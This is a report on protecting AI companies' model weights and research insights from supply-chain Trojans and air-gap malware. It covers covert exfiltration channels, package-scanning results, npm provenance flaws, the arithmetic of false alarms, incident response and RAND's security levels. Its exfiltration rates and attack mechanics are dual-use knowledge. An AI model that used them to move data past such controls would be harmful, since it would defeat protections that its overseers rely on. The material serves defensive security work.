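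Researchers at ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) built to attack air-gapped networks. The frameworks covered about 15 years and included agent.btz and Stuxnet. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. All of them spied on their victims, even Stuxnet, which collected information about engineering projects as well as causing damage.

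ESET classes most of the frameworks as "connected". In these, malware on an internet-connected computer prepares any drive plugged into it, and the drive then carries data between the attacker and the isolated network. In the rarer "offline" type, someone on site does this with a drive prepared in advance. About half of the frameworks could only send stolen data out, so the attackers could not give the malware new instructions.

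Several malware frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them. A sample of USBStealer dates from 2005, but researchers first described the framework publicly in 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. Three others are known only from leaked documents about the CIA's hacking tools.

Drives have remained the usual route since then. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. The group used a separate set of tools for each target.

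At the embassy, one drive had to make several trips between a connected computer and an isolated one. Malware on the connected computer copied itself to the drive. Someone took the drive to the isolated computer and, ESET believes, opened the malware, which was disguised as a folder and is therefore a Trojan in the sense used here. The malware then saved a description of the isolated computer to the drive. When the drive returned to the connected computer, the malware sent this description to the attackers and received programs to run. On the drive's next visit to the isolated computer, those programs ran without anyone opening anything. ESET never found two of the components and inferred what they did from the rest of the evidence.

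ESET could not establish how GoldenJackal infected the connected computers. Kaspersky had earlier reported that the group used Trojans and malicious documents to do this.

A North Korean group, APT37, ran a similar campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and named Ruby Jumper. It began with malicious Windows shortcut files, according to Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that the group used removable media to pass commands and information between isolated machines, and that five of the six tools it used were new to researchers.

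### From Windows offices to Linux clusters

AI clusters run almost entirely on Linux, which gives them some protection because every framework in the ESET study attacked Windows. More than three-quarters of the frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on a feature that starts programs automatically when someone inserts a drive, and neither would work in the same way on a Linux server. Researchers also seldom go into a data centre to plug a drive into a training machine.

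However, the record is a weak guide to what attackers can do, because ESET counted only malware that kept up a hidden offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker. This rule nearly guarantees that drives dominate the results. It excludes intruders who work through permitted connections, as Velvet Ant did, and it would exclude malicious training code that entered once, caused damage and never reported back.

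Security companies also have trouble seeing such attacks. They discover much new malware through reports from their products, and ESET acknowledges that computers on air-gapped networks send none. Those products also run mostly on Windows computers, so the companies probably know even less about attacks on isolated Linux systems.

Operation Highland is the best public counterexample, since the attackers spent years on Linux machines with no direct internet connection. The network was segmented rather than fully air-gapped, and no public case seems to show a breach of a fully air-gapped Linux cluster. Still, AI companies' networks are probably more like this one than like those in any of the attacks carried on removable drives.

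The choice of carrier does transfer from the Windows cases. The embassy's staff, the suppliers' engineers and whoever used the agent.btz drive were all moving data that they were allowed, or at least able, to move. On a research network, the equivalent traffic is mostly code, and there is far more of it.

### Radio, sound, light and heat

Researchers have also found many ways to get data out of a computer that has no network connection and no drive plugged in. Malware makes some part of the computer give off a signal that encodes the data, and a nearby phone, microphone, camera or second computer picks it up. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has developed dozens of these techniques.

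The table gives the best rate measured in each of four experiments. The last three columns show how long each channel would take at that rate to send a typical 256-bit encryption key, a page of 2,000 characters and one terabyte of model weights.

| Channel | Greatest distance | Best rate | Key | Page | Terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from a screen cable to a phone (2014) | 7 metres | 480 bits a second | Half a second | 33 seconds | Over 500 years |
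| Ultrasound between two laptops (2013) | 20 metres | 20 bits a second | 13 seconds | 13 minutes | Over 12,000 years |
| Noise of cooling fans to a phone (2016) | 8 metres | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 18 hours | About a million years |
| Heat between neighbouring computers (2015) | 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 12 weeks | Over 100 million years |

Light can travel farther, and Guri notes that cameras can read indicator lights from tens or even hundreds of metres away. Guri also reports that a keyboard's status lights can send hundreds of bits a second to a suitable sensor. New methods keep appearing, including one from October 2026 that leaks data through a computer's control over USB power, including changes in how a connected phone charges (Ahmed, 2026, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*).

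All of these experiments begin with malware already running on the isolated computer. They test ways of getting data out, so an attacker would first have to get into the network by some other means. The receiver also has to be close by, and a data centre full of fans and other electronics is noisier than most laboratories.

These channels are too slow for stealing a large model's weights. By comparison, a portable drive that copies a gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes to copy a terabyte. But the faster channels could send an encryption key or a short description of an algorithmic insight in minutes. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to read them.

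ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used such a channel, and advises organisations to deal with USB drives first. RAND lists badBIOS, malware that a security researcher claimed in 2013 to have caught communicating by ultrasound, but nobody else has confirmed that it existed. States have at least built equipment for sending data by radio from isolated computers. A catalogue of NSA tools that leaked in 2013 included a USB plug with a hidden radio transmitter, which would work much better than a screen cable used as an improvised aerial.

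Some leaks need no malware, because ordinary equipment gives off signals. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an army cipher machine produced a small burst of radio energy for each letter it encrypted. Bell Labs staff then listened to a working cipher centre from about 80 feet away across a street and recovered roughly three-quarters of its messages within hours, according to the Hindustan Times. Modern researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000, RAND notes. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought such leaks were too slow for stealing a whole set of model weights, but the leaks could give an attacker the key that protects the weights.

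## How developers detect Trojans before and after installation

The best time to catch a Trojan is before anyone installs it, when it has stolen nothing and there is nothing to clean up. Companies have five main ways to try: pinning versions, using internal mirrors, scanning packages, checking provenance records and waiting before installing new releases. Only scanning examines what the code does. The others check a package's version, its origin or how long it has been public, and a Trojan can pass all of them.

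### Pinned versions and internal mirrors

Developers can pin a dependency by naming one exact version instead of a range. A lockfile pins all of a project's dependencies, and most lockfiles also store a hash of each package, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If someone has changed the file since the hash was recorded, its new hash won't match the stored one and the installer will reject it.

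A pin shows only that the package is the same one the project used before. If a developer refreshes the lockfile while a malicious version is the newest, the pin keeps the Trojan in place, and colleagues who install from that lockfile get it too. In September 2026 an attacker released a poisoned version of dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI assistants to other software, and it remained the latest version for just under 36 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the security company CloudSEK advised treating any lockfile that names this version as a sign of compromise.

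*YUL* (2026), a paper on coding agents and supply-chain security, points out that attackers already know and use flaws in outdated dependencies. Developers therefore also have to update pinned versions regularly, though each update can introduce a Trojan.

An internal mirror gives the company one place to apply its rules. Trent (2026, *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*) recommends that a company route all installations through a mirror that serves only approved packages and versions, and block workstations and build pipelines from reaching public registries directly. Without the block, a developer can bypass the mirror with one command typed outside the project. The mirror can also record which machine fetched which version, which helps a great deal after an attack.

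A package mirror copies whatever its rules permit, so the protection it offers depends on the other checks the company applies to new versions. It may also keep serving a saved copy of a malicious package after the public registry removes the original.

### Package scanners

Some scanners read a package's code without running it. Others install the package in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and record what happens. A sandbox that stops after installation misses a Trojan that runs only when a program imports the package, like the one Microsoft (2026) described in the July 2026 compromise of the AsyncAPI packages.

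The simplest scanners check code against hand-written rules. Datadog, which makes one called GuardDog, acknowledges that such tools detect a malicious package only if a rule exists for the signs the attacker left. Researchers have therefore trained detectors on examples instead.

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a trained detector on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025, of which 216 were malicious. The researchers could adjust the detector's sensitivity by setting the share of harmless releases it was allowed to flag.

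| Harmless releases flagged | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |

The best setting depends on who has to check the alarms. PyPI's maintainers had told earlier researchers that they could spare about 20 minutes a week, and PyPI had already abandoned a scanning trial because of false alarms. The strictest setting might be workable for them, at about two false alarms a day, but it misses more than half of the malicious releases. A company has far fewer packages to watch. Montaruli and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used. At the 10 per cent setting, it produced 46 false alarms in 37 days, which one engineer could check in a few minutes a day. No attack hit those packages during the trial,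 so it showed how much work false alarms would create for a company but not how many Trojans the detector would catch.

The detection rates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers took their list of malicious releases from public databases and from their own review of what the detectors flagged, so a Trojan that everybody missed would count as harmless. Detection at the 1 per cent setting also dropped from about 95 per cent on a standard research collection to 69 per cent on live releases from late 2024.

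Language models can examine unfamiliar code without a rule for each malicious technique. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages, varying the instructions and the randomness of the answers. The models found fewer than half of the malicious files in only 1.6 per cent of the setups, but more than half of their alarms were false in 51 per cent of the setups. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, made no errors in eight of its ten setups.

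To save money, however, Ryan and colleagues ran this part of the study on just 103 files, ten of them malicious. A model that catches three-quarters of malicious files on average would still find all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The harmless packages were also unusually small, with at most 260 lines of code. But most of the 13 models were small open ones, and today's best models would probably raise fewer false alarms.

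Large files cause a separate problem, because a model can read only a limited amount at once. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners built on three newer models analysed only 69 to 86 per cent of 512 large package files. A tool that first strips out irrelevant code raised this to at least 98.8 per cent and cut the miss rate for malicious files by up to 18.6 percentage points. All the researchers work for Socket, which sells a scanner of this type.

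Results from live use are more modest than GPT-4.1's near-perfect score. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes a system, partly based on a language model, that scanned more than 20,000 new PyPI packages over four months. Its developers reported 32 to PyPI, which confirmed and removed 19. The other 13 contacted outside servers in ways common to both malware and legitimate software.

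### What provenance proves

A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository a package came from and which automated process built it. It helps most when an attacker steals a publishing token and uploads a package from another computer, because the package will lack the usual record. The attackers who took over Axios published with the maintainer's credentials, so an installer that required a record could have rejected their versions, provided genuine Axios releases normally had one.

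Provenance could also have made the XZ Utils attack harder. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the release download differed from the public repository. A record showing that an automated process had built the download from the repository would have ruled out that difference. However, Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have added the same lines to the repository, hoping that nobody would notice.

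Several attacks in 2026 passed provenance checks because the attackers used the projects' real release pipelines. The TanStack packages passed, according to Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026). More than 30 Red Hat packages also passed in June, after attackers took over a maintainer's account, as BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes the same outcome in August's attack on keyv. In all three cases, the provenance record correctly named the repository and the pipeline, but the code was malicious.

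A flaw that researchers disclosed in October 2026 was worse because it let an outsider obtain a valid record without taking over anything the maintainer still used. It affected Trusted Publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025 to replace long-lived publishing tokens. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package. When that repository's release pipeline runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

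npm identified the repository by its name alone. If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become free, and whoever registered it could obtain credentials to publish the package. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which would have revealed the substitution, but npm did not check it. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages and demonstrated the attack on a package of its own, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

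A malicious release made this way carried a valid provenance record that named the attacker's repository. Users can compare that name with the project's expected repository, as Help Net Security advises, but this works only if they know the project has moved. A user who compares the record with one from an older, genuine release might find the same repository name on both, because the attacker now owns that name.

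Bloom reported the flaw in June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A package's first successful release now ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether this covers packages already published under the old system, and it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

GitHub had separately introduced staged publishing in May. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) explains that a release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. This would probably have stopped the TanStack attack if the project had used it, because the attackers had a token from the pipeline but no maintainer's account. It would be less effective against an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer.

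### A seven-day wait

A release delay, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version less than a set number of days old. It blocks an attack if somebody exposes the malicious version during the wait and the registry or the company removes it. The table applies a seven-day wait to four of the attacks.

| Attack | Time from malicious release to discovery | Would a seven-day wait have blocked it? |
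|---|---|---|
| TanStack (2026) | About half an hour | Yes |
| torchtriton (2022) | About five days | Probably |
| XZ Utils (2024) | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds (2020) | About nine months | No |

A seven-day wait before installing newly published packages would easily have blocked the malicious TanStack packages, because npm removed them within hours. The two infected workstations at OpenAI did not yet have this setting.

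It is less certain that the delay would have stopped the torchtriton Trojan. The exposure PyTorch (2022) reported fell within the week, but many nightly users would have exempted PyTorch from the delay to get the latest code. Exempting the name "torchtriton" would have let the Trojan in, but exempting only PyTorch's own registry would have kept the protection, because the fake package came from PyPI. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that Bundler, an installer for Ruby packages, sets its delay by registry for a related reason.

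Waiting longer to install updates would prevent a few more attacks, but a company that waited long enough to avoid the XZ Utils or SolarWinds compromises would be running software with many publicly known flaws.

*Package managers need to cool down* cites a review of ten supply-chain attacks by the developer William Woodruff, who found that eight had attack windows of less than a week. That share is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because the review could include only discovered attacks, and a noisy worm is much easier to discover than a backdoor meant for a few targets.

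The main JavaScript and Python installers all added release delays between September 2025 and spring 2026. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had tried Dependabot's delay, most commonly setting it to seven days. Dependabot has since made three days the default.

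Visual Studio Code now waits two hours before it updates extensions automatically. This delay is very short, but it is longer than the 18 minutes that the poisoned Nx Console extension behind the GitHub breach was available. The delay does not apply to manual updates, first-time installations, or extensions from a few trusted publishers.

### Free-riding and late fixes

One objection to waiting a week before installing a new release is that, if everyone did so, nobody would be left to discover the malware. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes a related moral argument that the delay protects careful users only because careless ones install the package first and get hacked. The essay proposes that the registry instead hold every new release in a queue for a few days so that scanners and volunteers can examine it. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes new packages wait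 two to ten days before they reach its testing edition.

In a Lobsters discussion opened by carlana, someone who had written an early post in favour of delaying the installation of new releases argued that people who wait are relying on security companies that scan releases for profit, so other users do not need to become victims for malware to be found. These companies can scan a release on its first day, however long users wait to install it. The TanStack attack supports this argument, since an automated analyser at the security company StepSecurity detected it (Kurmi, 2026, *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*).

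Delaying the installation of new releases works best against Trojans that scanners can recognise. It is less effective when scanners miss the Trojan and detection depends on people using the new release. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because he was running the affected version, and if every user had waited longer, he would have found it later. This does not mean that waiting fails to protect a company. A registry queue would be fairer and would also cover developers who forget to configure a delay, but a company can start using a delay today without waiting for the registries to agree.

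Delays also hold back security fixes, which matters more for companies that used to install them quickly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects took to adopt fixed releases from Maven, a package system used mainly for Java. The median was 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot and 10.4 days for those that let it propose every new version. A further seven days would add about 6% to the first figure and 67% to the second.

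Most tools therefore let urgent fixes skip the wait, and Dependabot does this automatically for security updates. The exemption works only once somebody has publicly identified the flaw. Maintainers sometimes release a fix before they disclose what it repairs, so that users can install it before attackers learn about the flaw. Such a fix looks like any other new version to the installer, so a company with a seven-day delay loses up to a week of that head start.

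### Signatures, behaviour and trusted images

Some Trojans will get through all of this, so companies also look for malware that is already running. The oldest method compares files with signatures, which are hashes or distinctive patterns from malware that researchers have already studied. Signatures catch old malware reliably and produce few false alarms, but they are poor at catching anything new, and CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware on its engineer's laptop. They also work only when there is a file to check. According to SC Media, the keyv worm's credential stealer ran in memory and finished before the installation did, leaving very little on disk.

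Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software looks for suspicious behaviour instead. It records which program started which, which files each one opened and which servers it contacted. It is normal for an installer to start a script. But if the script then reads SSH keys, browser cookies and cloud credentials within a few seconds and connects to a server that no machine in the company has contacted before, the combination justifies an alarm, even if no one has seen the malware before. At KnowBe4, EDR caught the fake engineer within minutes.

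Behaviour monitoring detects malware only after it starts to act. A Trojan can steal credentials in seconds, usually before an analyst reads the alarm. The alarm is still useful because the company may be able to cancel the credentials before the attacker uses them.

A company can also compare a workstation with a trusted system image, a known clean copy of the operating system and standard programs. Differences in system files or in the list of programs that start at login may reveal persistent malware. Trent mentions campaigns that planted fake copies of ordinary tools and added the attackers' own SSH keys, and a comparison that covered those locations would show both. The comparison is most reliable when run from outside the workstation's operating system, since malware with enough control can falsify the results of checks run within it.

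Comparing a machine with a reference image works better for an office laptop than for a developer's. The image can cover the operating system, but package Trojans arrive through the developer's projects, packages and home-made tools, which change every day. The comparison also cannot detect malware that has run once, stolen credentials and deleted itself.

### Network traffic and decoy credentials

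Stolen data has to leave over the network, so a company can look for unusual destinations, unusual volumes or connections at odd hours. This works much better for model weights than for passwords and keys. Attackers can send passwords and keys in a single short message to an ordinary destination. The keyv worm uploaded what it stole to GitHub, where developers at most AI companies send data all day.

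Decoy credentials avoid much of this ambiguity. The company puts a fake cloud key or password where malware is likely to look for one, such as the file where developers keep their real keys. The decoy opens nothing, but the service it appears to belong to raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single alarm is strong evidence that somebody has searched the machine. If every workstation has a different decoy, the alarm also shows which machine was searched.

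A decoy triggers no alert if the attacker steals it but never tries it, or recognises it as fake. It can also cause an occasional false alarm if a developer forgets what it is and uses it, or if an AI coding assistant that needs access to a service tries whatever key it finds.

### Ordinary work that looks like an attack

On most office computers, a program that nobody has seen before is suspicious, but developers create and install such programs all day. They also run scripts that download other programs, use SSH keys to log in to remote machines, and copy large files to cloud storage. The debuggers they use to find faults read other programs' memory, as did the malware that stole TanStack's publishing token. AI researchers often start jobs at night and move terabytes of data as part of their work.

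Coding assistants make Trojans harder to detect because they also read files and run commands. Bloom estimates that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells protection against this, but even a much lower figure would mean several installations every working day that no person had reviewed. Adebayo (2026) writes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that developer machines can run five or more such agents.

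A company can turn off the security alerts that its developers trigger most often. But a Trojan may need to do the same things that trigger those alerts, so the machines with the most valuable access can end up with the weakest monitoring.

### Two hundred false alarms for each infection

False alarms are an even bigger problem for Trojan detection than for insider monitoring, because infections are so rare on any given day. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 workstations, and one becomes infected every 100 days. The company's detector catches 99 per cent of infections and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of clean machines each day.

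Over 100 days the detector makes 200,000 daily checks, one for each machine on each day. At 0.1 per cent, these produce about 200 false alarms. The one infection produces an average of 0.99 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 200) ≈ 0.5%.

Now suppose the company runs a second test on every machine that raised an alarm, with the same accuracy and entirely independent of the first. Only 0.1 per cent of the 200 false alarms survive it, or 0.2 on average. The infection survives both tests with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. If both tests raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is

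0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.2) ≈ 83%.

The second test greatly reduces false alarms while missing almost no additional infections. But the calculation assumes that a clean machine that triggers a false alarm on the first test is no more likely than any other clean machine to trigger one on the second, which is rarely true. For example, installing a new library that compiles itself and downloads a component can trigger both the behaviour alarm and the network alarm. If the second test repeats one in five of the first test's false alarms, 40 false alarms remain, and only about 2.4 per cent of the double alarms are real.

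The two tests also tend to miss the same infections. Malware that shows little activity for a week leaves little for either test to detect, and malware that can switch off a machine's security software may disable both. A useful second test should rely on a different kind of evidence from the first. A decoy credential comes close to this, because ordinary work rarely triggers it and the service that raises the alarm runs on another computer.

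A company of this size could handle two false alarms a day. But analysts will, on average, correctly dismiss about 200 alarms before they meet a real one, and they may well have stopped looking closely by then. The assumed false-alarm rate also seems too low, because it implies that each developer, working in the way just described, sets off the detector only about once in three years. At a rate of 1 per cent, the analysts would face 20 false alarms a day.

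The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common infections are. Montaruli and colleagues' detector had the same false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but about half of its alarms were real because roughly one PyPI release in 425 was malicious. In the example, only one check in 200,000 coincides with an infection.

News of an attack can change the odds that a particular machine is infected within minutes. Suppose the company learns that a package was malicious, and its mirror's records show that ten workstations downloaded the bad version. If half of those were infected, an alarm from the same detector as before is about 99.9 per cent likely to be real on any of the ten. A simple record of who installed what may therefore help the analysts more than a better detector.

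### Responding to an infection

Deleting a malicious package does very little once its code has run. The malware may have copied itself elsewhere on the machine, as happened in the Mastra attack, and may also have stolen credentials or altered the developer's own projects. Trent reports that some packages stole credentials even when the developer cancelled the installation, because their scripts had already started.

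The usual response has five parts:

1. **Isolate the machine.** EDR software can cut it off from everything except the security team, who can then copy its memory and files as evidence. Switching it off would lose whatever was only in memory.
2. **Revoke sessions.** This logs the developer out everywhere, so that stolen session cookies stop working. A new password alone may leave existing sessions open.
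3. **Replace credentials.** The list should cover everything the malware could have reached, including keys for cloud services, code repositories, package registries and the training cluster.
4. **Rebuild the machine.** The company erases it and installs a trusted image. Restoring the whole of the developer's old folder from a backup could bring the malware back, so staff should recover documents and reviewed code and fetch the packages again.
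5. **Search for follow-on access.** The attacker may have used the stolen credentials before the company cancelled them.

Trent advises creating new keys before any lengthy investigation, and doing so on a clean computer because malware on the infected laptop can steal the new keys too. Developers should isolate the laptop before revoking stolen tokens. According to Strobes Security, the TanStack malware did further damage when victims revoked a stolen token, so revoking tokens while it was still running could have made matters worse.

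Replacing credentials is tedious and easy to leave unfinished. One developer may hold dozens, some in forgotten configuration files, and Trent notes that incomplete replacement left attackers with access in earlier incidents in 2026. Replacing some keys also interrupts other people's work. A training job that has been running for weeks may depend on one, and its owner will want to delay the replacement until the job finishes.

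The search for follow-on access has to cover the whole period since the infection, which at CircleCI began almost two weeks before the first alarm. Investigators look for new accounts, new keys and changed permissions, because any of these could let the attacker return after the company has replaced the stolen credentials. At an AI company, they also need to check the code that the developer's account submitted and the jobs it started on the cluster, since an altered file may still run there.

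A company cannot do all this for every alarm when 199 out of 200 are false. It can start with less disruptive, reversible steps, such as isolating the machine for an hour and ending its sessions, and rebuild the machine only in confirmed cases. Even these steps disrupt work, and a researcher locked out three times over false alarms will start looking for ways around the software.

The search also depends on the company having kept old records. A company that learned of the SolarWinds attack in December 2020 needed logs going back to March, and one that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none from the first six months.

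## Limiting what a compromised workstation can do

A large AI company should assume that an attacker already controls at least one of its workstations. Suppose it has 2,000 workstations, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of an infection that nobody notices. If infections are independent, the chance that all 2,000 stay clean for a year is 0.999^2000, or about 14 per cent. In practice, a poisoned package often infects several machines at once, so clean years would be somewhat more common than this, and infections in the other years would affect more machines.

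The company therefore needs defences that still work after the ones on the laptop have failed. RAND calls these independent security layers. A layer counts only if the company believes it would hold after attackers had completely defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. Level 3 requires two such layers, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight.

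### Controls that survive an infection

A Trojan running unnoticed on a researcher's laptop may be able to switch off the laptop's own protections, so the most useful controls at that point are the ones that other machines enforce.

Allowlisting works better on those other machines than on the laptop. A server that stores weights runs a few programs that rarely change, so the company can list them all and block everything else. An attacker who logs in to that server with stolen credentials then cannot easily run tools there. At level 4, RAND extends strict allowlisting to every device with access to the weights, although popular machine learning platforms would probably fail the security review.

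A company can also give researchers a second, much more restricted machine for anything that involves weights or powerful credentials, while they read email, browse the web and try out new packages on their ordinary laptop. RAND suggests a device as limited as a Chromebook, a laptop that does little besides run a web browser. A Trojan on the ordinary laptop then has no sensitive session to hijack. This fails if the researcher reaches the restricted machine through a remote session from the ordinary laptop, because malware there can watch the screen and type commands. A separate browser profile on the same laptop, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as one acceptable way to isolate research from general browsing, offers much less protection against a Trojan that can read both profiles.

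Disposable development environments limit how long a Trojan survives and how much it can reach. The developer works in a temporary virtual machine, usually on a company server. The company creates it from a clean image and deletes it when the task is finished. A malicious package installed there can reach only the files and credentials in that environment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend something similar for unfamiliar outside code, because a flaw in the tool that downloads a repository can let an attacker's code run during the download. But an environment for real work has to contain the project and some credentials, and malware can steal those in seconds. Deleting the environment also does not undo a malicious change that the developer has already submitted to the company's repository.

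Narrow, short-lived permissions reduce what the attacker can do at any given moment. If a researcher has permanent access to a sensitive system but needs it for only two hours a week, an attacker on the laptop can use that access at any time. Requiring the researcher to request access each time, and ending it after two hours, cuts the attacker's opportunity from 168 hours a week to two. This works well against malware that grabs whatever credentials it finds and leaves, but a patient attacker can wait for the next request and use the access then.

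Second-person approval has a similar weakness, since an attacker who controls two laptops can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. To counter this, RAND's level 4 requires at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that controls access to weights, so that an attacker cannot push one through overnight and other staff have time to object.

With signed builds, the cluster runs only code that carries the build pipeline's digital signature. An attacker who controls a laptop must therefore get malicious code past a reviewer and into the official codebase before it can run on the cluster. Researchers also lose the ability to run quick, unreviewed experiments there. Signing makes the pipeline a more valuable target, too. The attackers who compromised TanStack used the project's real pipeline, and their malicious packages passed provenance checks.

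A company can limit what an attacker steals after other defenses fail by dividing its research secrets into compartments and giving each researcher access only to those the job requires. If there are ten equal compartments and each researcher has access to only one, an infected laptop exposes a tenth of the secrets. The real figure would be higher because managers and system administrators usually need access to several compartments, and an attacker would look for their laptops.

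### The arithmetic of outgoing data

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If it enforces the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that cannot carry more, the limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software on those machines. The time a theft takes is

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second.

A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

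| What leaves | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 2.2 hours | 93 days | About 250 years |
| 250 gigabytes, a compressed copy of the same weights | 33 minutes | 23 days | 63 years |
| 100 kilobytes of code | Under a millisecond | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |

Rate limits protect weights far better than algorithmic insights. Many insights need less than a hundred kilobytes, which is a few thousand lines of code. A limit of 1 kilobit per second makes stealing the weights hopeless but delays the theft of a hundred kilobytes of code by only 13 minutes. To make the code take 93 days as well, the company would have to lower the limit to one bit every ten seconds, and nobody could work that way. Many insights are also on the researcher's laptop, outside the part of the network that the limit protects.

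Even for weights, the company should base its limit on much less than the full size of the file. RAND points out that a model still performs fairly well if a thief copies only four bits of each weight, which would shrink a model stored at 16 bits to a quarter of its size. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and a thief might get dangerous abilities from only some of them. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

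For level 3, RAND suggests a total limit of 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, this is 10 gigabytes a year, or about 2,500 bits per second. A thief who needed only a tenth of the file would have to go unnoticed for ten years. The intruders in Operation Highland left traces almost that old, but a model stolen over ten years would probably be obsolete before the thief could use it.

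Such limits are easy to get wrong. RAND gives the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes per hour, and describes this as about 100 bits per second. The correct figure is about 890, so RAND seems to have confused bits with bytes. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte per month, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 80 years to take a terabyte, but an attacker who took over all 50 accounts, or the system that enforces the quotas, could take it in 20 months. That is 60 times faster than RAND's suggested limit of 1 per cent per year, so a company needs to enforce a limit on the total as well as on each person.

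### RAND's levels for weights and insights

The table lists the measures that most affect workstations and what an attacker can reach from them. Each level also includes everything in the levels listed above it. The weight levels date from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the insight levels on 20 July 2026.

| Level | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only relevant groups of staff have access, and the company logs each use | EDR software on important machines |
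| 2 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; sensitive actions need a hardware key | Encrypted disks; approved browser extensions only; staff share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Staff cannot read weights directly, except on an isolated machine; two people approve changes to sensitive code | No personal devices; removable drives only by exception; temporary administrator permissions; separate environments for outside code; formal compartments |
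| 4 | Isolated storage with a hardware limit on outgoing data; strict allowlisting | Air-gapped production systems for the most sensitive work; no coding assistants that send data to outside companies; separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use | No remote work on insights; nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

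Level 2 for weights already makes a compromised laptop much less useful to an attacker, who must use it to reach a server because no laptop may hold a copy of the weights. The researcher must also use a hardware key for each sensitive action, or at least whenever more than about a minute has passed since the key was last used. The session cookie stolen at CircleCI would have been of little use against such a system.

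The biggest change for researchers comes at level 3, where even authorised people can no longer simply open the weights file. RAND offers three ways for them to keep working:

- They can use services that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on the weights, but only on a server with a strict limit on outgoing data.
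- They can work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic storage.

Checking a service for leaks is difficult. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which looks harmless but could leak the whole model if someone ran it billions of times. Much existing software for finding faults in models or studying how they work gives full access to the weights, so a company would have to rebuild or replace it to meet level 3.

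At level 4, the limit on outgoing data covers every connection to the weights. RAND suggests capping the total at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. It also proposes a test program that runs next to the weights and constantly tries to copy itself and contact the internet. If the program succeeds, the company learns about a gap in its isolation before an attacker finds it.

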